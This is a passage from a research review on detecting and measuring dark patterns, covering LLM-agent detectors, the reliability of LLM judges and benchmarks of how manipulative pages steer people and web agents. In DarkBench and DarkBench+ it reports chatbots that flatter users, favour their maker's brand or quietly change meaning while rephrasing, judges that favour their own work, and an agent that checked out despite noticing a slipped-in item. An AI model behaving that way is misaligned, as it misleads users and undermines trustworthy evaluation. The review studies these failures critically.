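Giving the agent the auditor's role made it find more real patterns, but half of its flags were now wrong, and F1 barely changed. The examples helped most, by cutting false alarms. The further gain from step-by-step reasoning was not statistically significant. With the best prompt, the agent's explanations were nearly always right, but the researchers checked them only where its label was correct.

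The figures imply that Cohen's kappa between the agent and the human labels, pooled over the eight patterns, rose from about 0.37 with the first prompt to 0.71 with the last. On sites where it finished the task, the agent therefore agreed with the labels almost as closely as the two trained annotators agreed with each other after discussion (kappa 0.737).

Performance varied a good deal by pattern:

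| Pattern | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prominence | Other elements draw attention away from the privacy controls | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Adding steps | A separate request for every email address or device | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Creating barriers | More proof of identity than the request needs | 91.3% | 85.7% |
| Feedforward ambiguity | A link for access requests that leads to something else | 94.1% | 76.2% |
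| Information without context | Instructions that appear only under "Contact Us" | 93.3% | 75.7% |
| Privacy maze | Instructions scattered over several pages | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Conflicting information | Pages that disagree on whether email requests are valid | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Hidden information | A rights section that omits a way to submit requests | 85.0% | 40.5% |

The result for hidden information is consistent with the agent finding 17 of 42 affected sites. The paper gives the "ground truth" rate as 21.1%, but 42 sites would be about 45% of those completed. The 21.1% figure is close to the share that the agent flagged, so it seems to describe the agent's answers instead of the human labels. The agent also flagged hidden information on 21.1% of the other 356 brokers, where the true rate could be about twice as high.

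### Unfinished runs and borrowed examples

Sun and colleagues excluded unfinished runs from all the accuracy figures. The agent finished 87% of the labelled sites and 79% of the others. Browser crashes and similar faults caused 27% of the failures, and security checks such as CAPTCHAs caused 26%. In another 24%, the agent reached a form but failed to reveal all its fields.

If the unfinished sites had as many dark patterns as the rest, counting them as misses would lower recall from 74% to about 65%. They may well have had more. In 10% of failures, the agent couldn't find any way to submit a request, which the researchers acknowledge could itself be the result of hidden information or a privacy maze. They still counted these cases as technical failures. This avoids accusing companies of dark patterns they may not have used, but it can inflate the detector's score.

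The worked examples are a second reason to expect lower accuracy elsewhere. To write them, two of the researchers grouped the patterns from the 100 labelled sites into subtypes and wrote a general scenario for each. They then tested the agent on the same 100 sites and used the results to choose the best prompt. They removed details about individual companies and added scenarios from the literature, so the agent probably didn't just recognise particular sites. But every subtype in the test had a matching example in the prompt, which wouldn't be true of new sites. The examples also showed the agent where these annotators draw their boundaries.

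Some of the improvement is surely real, since examples usually clarify a definition, but it is hard to say how much because nobody labelled the other 356 brokers. The published rates add up to about 2.5 flagged patterns per completed site in the labelled sample and 2.0 in the rest, even though the sample was random. If the first set of rates comes from the agent, it may have missed more patterns on sites that had not contributed examples. Chance or the larger number of unfinished runs could also explain the gap. Writing the examples from 50 labelled sites and testing on the other 50 would have given a clearer answer.

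Running the agent on all 456 brokers would cost roughly $240, at about $0.52 each. Sun and colleagues recommend using it to sort sites for human review. This suits the agent's errors, because most of its flags are right but a site without flags may still have problems it missed.

### Detection in the middle of a task

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin and colleagues tested whether a model could warn a browsing agent about dark patterns while it shopped or made bookings. At each step, the detector received a screenshot and the page's text, and had to identify any dark pattern and the element responsible. Of these tests, this one is the closest to detecting manipulation in AI-generated interfaces, because most of its tasks use websites that a Gemini model wrote. But Gemini was told to include a dark pattern, and people removed almost 70% of the results as faulty or repetitive, so the remaining patterns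 may be clearer than those a model produces without being asked.

GPT-5 gave the right answer at 71% of steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 61%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39% and GPT-4o at 32%. On the second measure, the share of tasks in which the detector identified a dark pattern at least once, GPT-4o came first with 73%, ahead of GPT-5 (69%), Flash (66%) and Pro (63%). GPT-4o evidently detected many patterns once and then missed them at later steps. It would therefore rank first on a benchmark that only checks whether a whole flow contains a dark pattern, but last on one that needs each screen labelled.

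Neither measure shows how often the detectors raised false alarms, although the project could test this on the clean version it has of every generated task. Cuvin and colleagues also assumed a perfect detector when they measured how much warnings protect agents, so real detectors that miss about three in ten tasks would protect them less.

### Where detectors fail

Some tricks don't appear in the evidence a detector receives. Pandey attributes most of the tool's misses to patterns that appear only several clicks into a site, past where its crawler stops. The agent in the data-broker study went further but still couldn't read some PDFs or pass security checks. Generated code should cause fewer of these problems, because the tester has the files and can run the page without a CAPTCHA. But if the model wrote only the front end, the tester still won't know what the server would do.

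Omissions are hard to detect even when the detector has the whole page. DPGuard's F1 for hidden costs was 0.27 on phones and 0.25 on websites, and a screenshot can't show a price that appears only later. Sun and colleagues trace many of their agent's misses to disguised links and sections that stay closed until clicked. They suggest having the agent expand everything before it classifies the page. For information that is missing altogether, a checklist would be more useful. If the checklist says that a sign-up page should state the renewal price, the detector can search for the price and report that it isn't there.

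To find patterns that span several pages, a detector has to keep track of information from earlier pages. The agent was good at finding added steps, which are visible on the page where they occur, but much worse at finding privacy mazes, where each page may look harmless. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model loses or compresses early pages as the record of its visit grows, but they didn't test this. Having the agent keep a list of key facts, such as every submission method listed on a site, would test the explanation and probably improve the agent's performance.

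Most false alarms come from designs that are assertive but honest. Pandey's tool flagged legitimate marketing pop-ups, cookie notices and welcome screens because they were large or added clicks. It also misclassified slow network connections as deliberate delays. In the data-broker study, the agent had to decide whether a request for identification was a reasonable safeguard, which people also disagree about. The researchers suggest letting it answer "uncertain" instead of forcing a yes or no. Benchmark builders should also include many assertive but honest designs among the clean examples, because testing a detector only on plain pages would not reveal these false alarms.

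Detectors may miss rare patterns without anyone noticing. DPGuard scored zero on phone screens that make prices hard to compare, but there were only seven examples. It also scored zero on offers to unlock features by watching adverts, despite 67 examples, so a lack of examples doesn't always explain the failure. Sun and colleagues excluded six of the 14 patterns their annotators found because each occurred fewer than 20 times. That was statistically sensible, but the F1 of 80.7% therefore covers only the eight more common patterns.

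Detectors also become outdated as designs change. Systems such as UIGuard need their rules updated whenever a new trick appears, and Pandey expects slang and other languages to make a classifier trained on phrases from 2024 less accurate. A multimodal model is easier to update because a researcher can add a definition to its prompt, but DPGuard did worse on websites than on phones, which suggests that such models don't adapt equally well to every setting. The designs of generated interfaces could change with every model release, so anyone who uses a detector to compare models should have people label a fresh sample of each new model's pages, including some that the detector marked as clean.

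## Can a language model replace human annotators as the judge?

Testing a dozen models on a thousand artifacts each requires more labels than a small team can produce, so researchers often have another model assign them. An LLM judge can label about as well as a person when the label depends on something obvious, such as whether a chatbot refused a request. On subtler labels, it may make different mistakes on different models' work, which distorts the comparison between them, so people still have to label a sample from every model. Most of the evidence concerns chatbot replies and other text, but the methods also apply to interfaces.

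### Setting up and checking a judge

To use a model as a judge, researchers give it the artifact and the codebook's definitions, and ask for a yes or no on each pattern. They usually set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero to make the answers nearly repeatable. But Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small changes to the set-up, such as a reworded prompt or a different model, moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They advise against LLM annotation for concepts on which experts genuinely disagree, which would rule it out for much of deceptive design.

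To check the judge, people label a sample without seeing the judge's answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's sensitivity (recall) and its specificity, the share of clean artifacts it passes. Kappa is also useful, but it doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. Whoever wrote the judge's prompt should not have seen the sample. The people's agreement with each other gives a standard for assessing the judge's agreement with them.

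*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models would help with research misconduct, and used two language models to label each response as compliance or refusal. Three people independently labelled 1,000 of the responses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.878. Against their consensus, GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.857 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.868, so either model agreed with the people almost as well as they agreed with each other. But refusals are much easier to recognise than manipulation.

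### DarkBench

*DarkBench* uses judges for manipulation itself. Its researchers wrote prompts meant to provoke six behaviours, had models write more in the same style, and reviewed the results. The final 660 prompts cover these categories:

- Brand bias: the chatbot makes its own company or products look better.
- User retention: it tries to create a sense of friendship.
- Sycophancy: it is even slightly untruthful to reinforce the user's views.
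- Anthropomorphization: it suggests that it is a person.
- Harmful generation: it produces dangerous content, such as an essay recommending starvation diets.
- Sneaking: it changes the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it. (In interface taxonomies, sneaking means hiding or delaying information.)

Fourteen models from five companies answered each prompt once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then each judged all 9,240 answers, and three people labelled 1,680 examples for comparison.

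| Category | Kappa with humans: Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | Rate found: Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful generation | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| Anthropomorphization | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 18% | 40% | 35% |
| User retention | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Sycophancy | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Brand bias | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 15% | 19% | 29% |
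| Sneaking | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| All categories | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 32% | 43% | 48% |

The paper's headline figure, that 48% of conversations contained a dark pattern, is based on GPT-4o's judgments alone. With Claude as the judge, it would have been 32%.

Harmful generation substantially raises the overall kappas, which range from 0.70 to 0.75. It is the category least related to manipulation, because a chatbot that writes the diet essay has done what the user asked. The other five categories average a kappa of 0.52 to 0.60, depending on the judge.

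For sycophancy, GPT-4o found 87% of the cases people had marked, while Claude found 43% and Gemini 35%. For sneaking, GPT-4o found 95%, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 53% of the answers people considered clean, compared with about 43% for Gemini and 20% for Claude. Sneaking is hard to judge. For example, one prompt asks for a grammatical rephrasing of "Traditional news outlets are obsolete and irrelevant today", and almost any rephrasing changes the tone a little.

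The researchers did not report how well the three human annotators agreed with each other, so the kappa of 0.42 might mean that GPT-4o judged badly or that the definition was too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

### Do the rankings hold anyway?

The researchers acknowledge the low kappas but argue that the "summary statistics over models and dark patterns remain consistent". This is possible in principle, because a judge that makes the same kinds of error equally often on every model's answers will get the rates wrong but still rank the models correctly.

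This argument can be tested with the published rates for each judge. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. When models are ranked by their average rate across all six categories, the correlation is at least 0.98 for every pair of judges. All three judges found the fewest dark patterns in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the most in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. So the argument holds for the overall ranking, at least when the judges are compared with each other.

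The correlations are all at least 0.97 for harmful generation, but they are 0.66, 0.74 and 0.92 for sneaking. The Claude judge flagged sneaking in 75% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers and 56% of Claude 3 Haiku's. The Gemini judge reversed the order, flagging 70% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers and 80% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Both judges scored the same answers, so a difference in samples can't explain the reversal.

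Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave itself a better rank on sneaking than either of the other judges did, which looks like favouritism. On brand bias, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave itself a worse rank than the others did, while the researchers' own check found possible favouritism by the Gemini judge.

The overall order is probably stable largely because the models differ so much in the easier categories. GPT-4o's rates for harmful generation run from 15% to 86%, and judging errors are unlikely to reverse a gap that large. They could more easily change the order of models that differ by only a few points.

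Agreement between judges also doesn't show that people would rank the models the same way. The human labels cover about 120 answers per model if the researchers spread them evenly. That would be enough for a rough human ranking, but the paper doesn't include one.

### DarkBench+

*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extends the benchmark to 10 categories, 24 subcategories and 2,088 items in Chinese and English, and tests nearly 40 models. The new categories include asymmetry abuse, in which a model exploits a user's lack of knowledge, and substantive evasion, in which it avoids the question. Two others apply only to models that show their reasoning: credibility hijacking, which makes an answer seem more reliable than it is, and sophistry, the deliberate use of bad arguments. The definition of sophistry raises the problem of intent again, because a judge who sees a fallacy can't tell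 whether the model intended it.

The labelling has three stages:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4-Flash judge each answer, and the majority decides. If all three choose different subcategories, human experts decide.
2. Three experts independently label a sample of about 23% of the dataset, with at least 20 items from each subcategory.
3. The researchers compare the experts with the majority vote, study the disagreements and revise the judges' prompts.

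This is a better design than using one judge's labels for the headline result. The researchers say they calculated Fleiss' kappa among the experts and Cohen's kappa between the experts and the vote, but the paper gives neither value. If they calculated Cohen's kappa on the sample they had used to revise the prompts, it would also overstate agreement.

The average rate was 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. User retention was again very common (72.4% and 75.2%), while anthropomorphization was rare (4.2% and 2.1%). Qwen3-235B's rate of user retention was nine percentage points higher in English than in Chinese, and the researchers attribute such gaps to the models' training data. But the judges also worked in the language of each item, so if they were more lenient in Chinese, the same gap could appear even if the tested model behaved the same way in both languages.

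Two of the judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the tested models. GPT-4o's rate was well below average and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was above it, so the results show no consistent favouritism, though they don't rule it out.

The researchers also excluded safety refusals, which penalises cautious models. A model that refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to 10 of the other 20 would have a harmful-answer rate of 50%, rather than the 10% it would have if refusals were counted.

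### Models disagree where people disagree

A low kappa between a model judge and a human can have causes other than the judge's errors. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes/no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, with 100 texts from each. The three researchers and 13 models labelled every text with the same codebooks. The researchers did not discuss cases, so they had no shared conventions that the models lacked.

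| | Agreement between humans (alpha) | Agreement between models and humans (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The right-hand column leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest and weakest model. Models agreed with humans more when humans agreed more with each other, and largely the same texts were difficult for both. In the first group of studies, the models matched one person 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, and 66% of the time when they disagreed.

 

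Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the codebook for one of the 14 studies. With clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement between the human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64, while two small older ones got worse. The annotators were labelling the same texts a second time, which may have helped them, but the models had no such advantage.

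These results support suspecting the codebook before the judge when agreement is low. They don't show that judges are unbiased, because a judge can agree with people as often as people agree with each other and still lean consistently towards "yes". The coding also mostly covered topics such as taxes and fiscal policy. The category closest to manipulative copy was emotive rhetoric, on which the human annotators agreed about as often as expected by chance (alpha −0.02).

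Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts remain ambiguous. If 350 of 1,000 components are clearly deceptive and another 150 are disputable, the rate is between 35% and 50%.

### A judge of interface improvements

In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge material closer to generated interfaces. Their system, AMUSER, sends simulated users through bank and fashion websites and suggests improvements. GPT-5.4 judged whether each suggestion would be useful.

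Three experts checked 43 suggestions. GPT-5.4 approved 43% of those that most of the experts had rejected (a false-positive rate of 0.43). After the researchers added an instruction to be "very harsh" and answer no unless three human annotators would all agree, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.48. That is a change of only about two labels out of 43, and the researchers report no test of the instruction on new items.

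The paper compares the judge's 0.48 with an average kappa of 0.724 between experts, but the experts reached that level after debating their answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.38 when they worked independently and 0.72 after the debate. The judge's score therefore looks better next to the experts' independent agreement than next to the published 0.724, although matching a majority is easier than matching one person.

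A newer judge, GPT-5.5, reached 0.591. Under this judge, the share of AMUSER's suggestions rated useful rose from 44.7% to 63.9%. AMUSER still ranked ahead of the two rival methods overall, but the scores changed so much that a benchmark has to rescore its old results when it changes its judge.

### Do judges favour their own work?

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that answer yes or no to separate criteria, as a judge of deceptive design would. They measured how often a judge passed work that had failed a criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for work from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 suggests that the judge favours its own work.

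On programming tasks, where tests determine correctness, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that penalise a fault were more vulnerable to this bias than those that reward a merit, which is a problem for scoring deceptive patterns, since every one is a fault. Llama 4 Maverick did not favour itself on HealthBench, where its ratio was 0.71. Majority votes by several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

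Some of a model's apparent favouritism towards its own answers may only be weak judging. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to see that its own answer is wrong, and would miss the errors in another model's answer just as easily. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared judges' votes for themselves with their votes for other models on problems the judges had failed to solve. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant.

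The effect can also be tiny. In the research-misconduct benchmark, GPT-5.5 found about one percentage point more refusals in OpenAI's responses than Claude Opus 4.7 did. Clear labels probably leave less room for favouritism, though the programming results show that they don't always prevent it.

### Correcting the observed rate

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate from the judged one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let θ be the true share of deceptive artifacts, p the share that the judge flags, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The flags consist of real cases that the judge catches and clean artifacts that it wrongly flags:

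p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms with θ gives:

p = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The second line shows that even a poor judge preserves the expected order of the models if Se and Sp are the same for every model and add up to more than 1. A model with a higher true rate then has a higher expected judged rate, though the gaps between models are smaller.

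Suppose that two models both produce deceptive designs 40% of the time. The judge detects 75% of each model's deceptive designs, but model B more often produces bold, honest designs that the judge wrongly labels as deceptive.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Real cases flagged | 30% | 30% |
| Clean artifacts flagged | 6% | 12% |
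| Judged rate | 36% | 42% |
| Corrected with each model's own specificity | 40% | 40% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 0.85 | 35% | 45% |

Model B looks worse only because of the judge. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's average specificity widens the false gap from 6 points to 10.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the labels with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making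 weaker claims when they are low or differ between models.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 artifacts from each model in the example, and people have labelled 100 deceptive and 100 clean ones from each to measure the judge's errors. By the standard large-sample formula, model A's corrected rate is 40% plus or minus about 9 points, and the difference between the models is uncertain by plus or minus about 15 points. Having the judge score more artifacts would barely reduce these margins, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample.

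Applying the formula to sneaking in *DarkBench* changes the Claude judge's rate from 49% to roughly 52%, the Gemini judge's from 66% to roughly 49%, and the GPT-4o judge's from 79% to roughly 62%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates falls from 30 points to about 13, which suggests that much of the original disagreement came from differences in how strict the judges were.

Error rates measured on one kind of material may not apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 for a judge of whether two review comments were similar. The sample contained no pairs of human-written comments, so applying the correction to those pairs relied on an untested assumption. The correction also fails when a judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with a recall of about 0.2 that reported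 a rate of 0% for one batch, and concludes that only independent human labels could put a limit on the true rate.

### When the judge and the tested model share errors

A judge can favour a related model without recognising its work. If both learned from shop pages with a large button for staying and a small link for leaving, the related model may produce that design by default and the judge may pass it as normal.

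Suppose two models each produce deceptive designs 40% of the time, and the judge's specificity is 0.90 for both. If the judge catches 75% of the deceptive designs from an unrelated model but only 55% of those from a related one, the judged rates are 36% and 28%. The related model appears 8 percentage points better, although the two are equally deceptive.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 25% of deceptive designs and their errors are independent, their majority vote misses about 16%. If all three miss the same designs, the vote still misses 25%, and their perfect agreement on those designs makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

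Choosing judges from companies whose models are not in the test reduces the risk, but models from different companies may have learned from the same web pages. People therefore need to label a random sample of each tested model's artifacts that every judge passed.

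## Does a high score mean that users are misled?

Annotators could agree on every label even if the designs they labelled changed nobody's behaviour. Dark patterns are common, presumably because companies keep the ones that make money, but Strahilevitz (2022) warns in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, a set of slides for California's privacy regulator, that their spread does not prove that they work.

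### Experiments on people

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) report two controlled experiments on large samples of American adults, weighted to match the online population. In the first, people answered questions about themselves for about ten minutes and were then offered identity-theft protection. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, they believed they would have to pay for it, but the researchers took no money and explained the experiment afterwards.

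People who saw mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up as people who saw a neutral offer, and those who saw aggressive ones were almost four times as likely. Both versions therefore meet the two researchers' own criterion for a dark pattern, which is that it doubles sign-ups. Only the aggressive version provoked a strong backlash, so a company could use mild dark patterns to double its sign-ups without many customers resenting it.

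The second experiment compared individual patterns. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Emotionally loaded wording and claims about what other people were doing worked moderately well, while "must act now" messages had no measurable effect on whether people bought. A scheme that gives each pattern one point therefore scores a "must act now" banner the same as a concealed price.

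Nouwens and colleagues (2020) tested cookie banner designs on 40 people. Removing the opt-out button alone raised consent by over 20 percentage points, according to *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026). The effect was large, but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few participants.

Other evidence is weaker. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, every pattern tested made people more impulsive about buying than a control page did. But the shopping was hypothetical, and people may buy more impulsively when they aren't spending real money.

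### Benchmarks that measure steering

Several benchmarks give a browsing agent an ordinary task on a page with a dark pattern and check whether the agent does what the pattern was designed to make users do. Three of them also tested people.

The largest is *DECEPTICON*, with 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. A typical task is to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a page that has already selected premium shipping. If the shipping stays in the order, the pattern has worked, even if the shopper also bought the right flowers. On versions of the generated tasks without the patterns, agents and people almost always completed the task and never got the unwanted result, so Cuvin and colleagues can attribute the unwanted results to the patterns.

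The patterns steered the 200 human participants in 31% of generated tasks and 33% of real ones. They steered the six agents in an average of 71% of generated tasks and 66% of real ones, so the paper's headline figure of over 70% fits the generated tasks better. The most resistant agent, built on OpenAI's o3, was steered in 60% of generated tasks and 55% of real ones.

| Category in *DECEPTICON* (generated tasks) | People steered | Agents steered (average of six) |
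|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 55% | 70% |
| Obstruction | 44% | 94% |
| Forced action | 34% | 62% |
| Misdirection | 23% | 55% |
| Urgency | 23% | 69% |
| Social proof | 18% | 86% |

*SusBench* uses a browser extension to insert one of nine types of dark pattern into live shop, restaurant and airline websites while someone is using them. Guo and colleagues told their 29 participants only that they were in a simulated shopping study, and 25 of them thought the patterns were part of the sites. Participants avoided the patterns 67.5% of the time, and the five AI agents tested avoided them between 62% and 68% of the time.

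*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents and 22 people on 16 mock websites built for the study, each with one dark pattern. Each person did half of the tasks alone and half while supervising an agent, so each percentage for people working alone comes from only about 11 participants.

Neither of these two studies included versions of its tasks without the manipulative design. Someone who wanted the protection plan anyway counts as steered, so the failure rates, unlike *DECEPTICON*'s, don't isolate the effect of the design.

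### Which patterns work on people?

Despite these differences, the results for several patterns are very similar. The table converts avoidance rates into the share of cases in which the pattern succeeded.

| Pattern | Guo and colleagues | Tang and colleagues, people alone | Luguri and Strahilevitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 82% | 80% | Among the strongest |
| Preselected option | 56% | 67% | – |
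| Trick wording | 53% | 55% | Among the strongest |
| Shaming | 15% | 0% | Moderate (loaded wording) |
| False social proof | 9% | 0% | Moderate |
| Urgency | – | 0% | No effect on buying |
| Visual prominence | 0% | 9% | – |

The evidence of an effect on users is strongest for hidden information, trick wording and obstruction, which were effective in a controlled experiment and in at least one of the benchmarks. The evidence for preselection is also good, and it belongs to the sneaking category, which worked best on people in *DECEPTICON*. The figures for hidden information need some caution, because *SusBench* counted shoppers as avoiding it only if they clicked a line of text to reveal an extra fee, and participants in a simulated purchase had little reason to care about the fee.

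The evidence on urgency is conflicting. Urgency steered people in 23% of the *DECEPTICON* tasks that used it, but Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Koh and Seah in which countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older consumers. A fake timer may sway someone choosing between products but not someone deciding whether to buy an unwanted service.

A broad label such as "forced action" can be a poor guide to how often people give in. In *SusBench*, people gave in to forced action in 8% of cases, and a typical example urged them to download an app but also offered a less obvious link to continue on the web. Tang and colleagues' participants gave in to forced registration, which some thought was normal, in 60% of cases and to forced disclosure of information in 75%.

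Of the common labels, visual prominence has the weakest evidence of an effect on users. In *SusBench*, nobody chose the option that a false hierarchy promoted. There were probably only about 20 trials, so the true rate could still be around 15%. Participants also had a specific task that was unrelated to the promoted offers. A large button might have more effect on people who don't care which option they choose, as many don't with cookie banners.

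None of these experiments isolates the effect of colour. *DECEPTICON*'s misdirection category includes contrasting colours, but also shaming and trick questions, so its 23% can't be attributed to any one of them. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that colour psychology, the label given to 226 of the instances in Chen and colleagues' shop audit, affects behaviour. The green button in the first section's cancellation dialog is the only feature that all three taxonomies cover, but it may be the least likely to keep a member who came to cancel.

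In these results, people mostly resist shaming and popularity messages, which are easy to recognise. Hidden information succeeds most often, but annotators and detectors often miss it. A scheme that counts what annotators notice most easily may therefore give many points to ineffective tricks and miss some effective ones.

However, *Designed to Deceive*, a University of Chicago Department of Computer Science article about a later study by Strahilevitz and others, concludes that knowing about dark patterns isn't enough to protect people from them.

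### Can agents stand in for users?

Experiments on people are slow, and some would be unethical because they exploit emotional weaknesses. Guo and colleagues suggest using agents for a first round of tests. Their agents avoided roughly as many patterns as people did and, like people, had trouble with hidden information, preselection and trick wording.

People avoided 44% of preselected options, while the agents avoided between 13% and 37%. Even the largest gap between people and agents was not statistically significant, but the samples were too small to show that the two are equally susceptible.

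*DECEPTICON* gives a clearer reason for doubt, because agents were more than twice as susceptible as people overall and the categories ranked differently by effect. Spearman's rank correlation between the agent and human results in its table is only 0.14. Social proof had the least effect on people but the second-largest on agents, so anyone who used these agents to decide which patterns to remove first would give it far too much attention.

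Agents don't fall for social proof in every study, either. They avoided it about 93% of the time in *SusBench*, as did all six of Tang and colleagues' agents. The tasks may explain the difference. A claim that a product is popular looks like useful evidence to an agent that has to buy the "best" air fryer, but a message that thousands of people have started a free trial is irrelevant to an agent that has to buy a jacket. Both messages are labelled social proof, but their effect depends on what the user is trying to do.

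When people and agents fail on the same design, they often do so for different reasons. Tang and colleagues found that people skimmed pages and followed habits, while agents prioritized finishing the task. When a site slipped a duplicate item into the cart, 70% of people noticed and corrected it, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed it but checked out anyway.

In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested agents in TrickyArena, an environment of four websites with 14 dark patterns that researchers can switch on and off. A single pattern succeeded 41% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by agent, from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. The study had no human comparison.

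A low rate of falling for manipulative designs didn't necessarily mean good judgement, because some agents got stuck before they reached the manipulation. Ersoy and colleagues found that the agents best at completing tasks were the most susceptible. Cuvin and colleagues saw the same trend within the Qwen-2.5-VL family, where the smallest model was manipulated in 38.5% of tasks and the largest in 73.7%. If a benchmark used the latest agents as test users, its manipulation scores could therefore rise after an upgrade even if the designs stayed the same.

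Agents also respond to things that people can't see. When Ersoy and colleagues changed the code of a subscription pop-up while barely changing its appearance, susceptibility fell by 62.5% for one agent and 42% for another. In *SusBench*, agents that read the page's code as well as its image were better than image-only agents at closing pop-up adverts, because they could find the faint close button in the code. Some of these code-reading agents were worse at spotting disguised adverts, because their software outlined the button without the small "Advertisement" label above it.

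Agents are useful for finding where an unwanted outcome is possible on a generated site. Before using an agent to estimate how many people would reach that outcome, researchers would have to compare its behavior with people's behavior on the same kind of page, and repeat the comparison whenever they changed the agent.

### Changing only the suspect element

The design of *MISVIS-AgentBench*, a benchmark of misleading charts, would suit generated interfaces well. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads a dashboard and submits a decision, such as which region should get priority. Each of the 140 tasks has one version with an honest chart and one with a misleading chart, for instance one whose title contradicts its trend. The two versions are otherwise identical. Every task offers the correct decision, the one the misleading chart suggests, and an irrelevant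 one.

The comparison separates the effect of the chart from the difficulty of the task:

Attributable failure rate = tasks solved only with the honest chart ÷ all tasks solved with the honest chart

Thirteen agents solved 77% of tasks with honest charts and 43% with misleading ones. The attributable failure rate was 48.9%, or 689 failures in 1,409 tasks. In 616 of those failures, the agent chose exactly the decision the misleading chart suggested, which is good evidence that the charts steered the agents instead of just confusing them.

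"Attributable" is slightly too strong, because an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time even if the page hasn't changed. The published figures imply that agents solved 67 tasks only with the misleading chart, and many of those were probably luck. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 37 tasks only with the honest chart and 15 only with the misleading one. Testing the agents twice on the honest version would show how often results change by chance.

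For the cancellation dialog, researchers could make a twin in which the two buttons have the same size and colour and everything else stays the same, including the warning and the missing close button. They would randomly show one version to each person who wants to cancel, and record whether that person cancels, stays or gives up. The effect of the buttons is then a simple difference:

Effect = share who stay with the original − share who stay with the twin

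To measure the effect of the warning, researchers would compare the original with a twin that leaves it out. If the model omitted a close button or a renewal price, the twin would add it. Researchers should also test a version with all the suspect elements changed, because patterns can work together. In TrickyArena, some patterns that never succeeded alone succeeded when other patterns appeared on the same site.

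Giving people a goal makes the results easy to score but less realistic. A participant told to cancel a pretend membership has no discount to lose, so the warning may seem weaker than it would to a real member. Luguri and Strahilevitz's method gets closer to real behaviour by making people think they are spending their own money, but it requires deceiving them and carefully explaining the deception afterwards.

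### Should the score measure effects or features?

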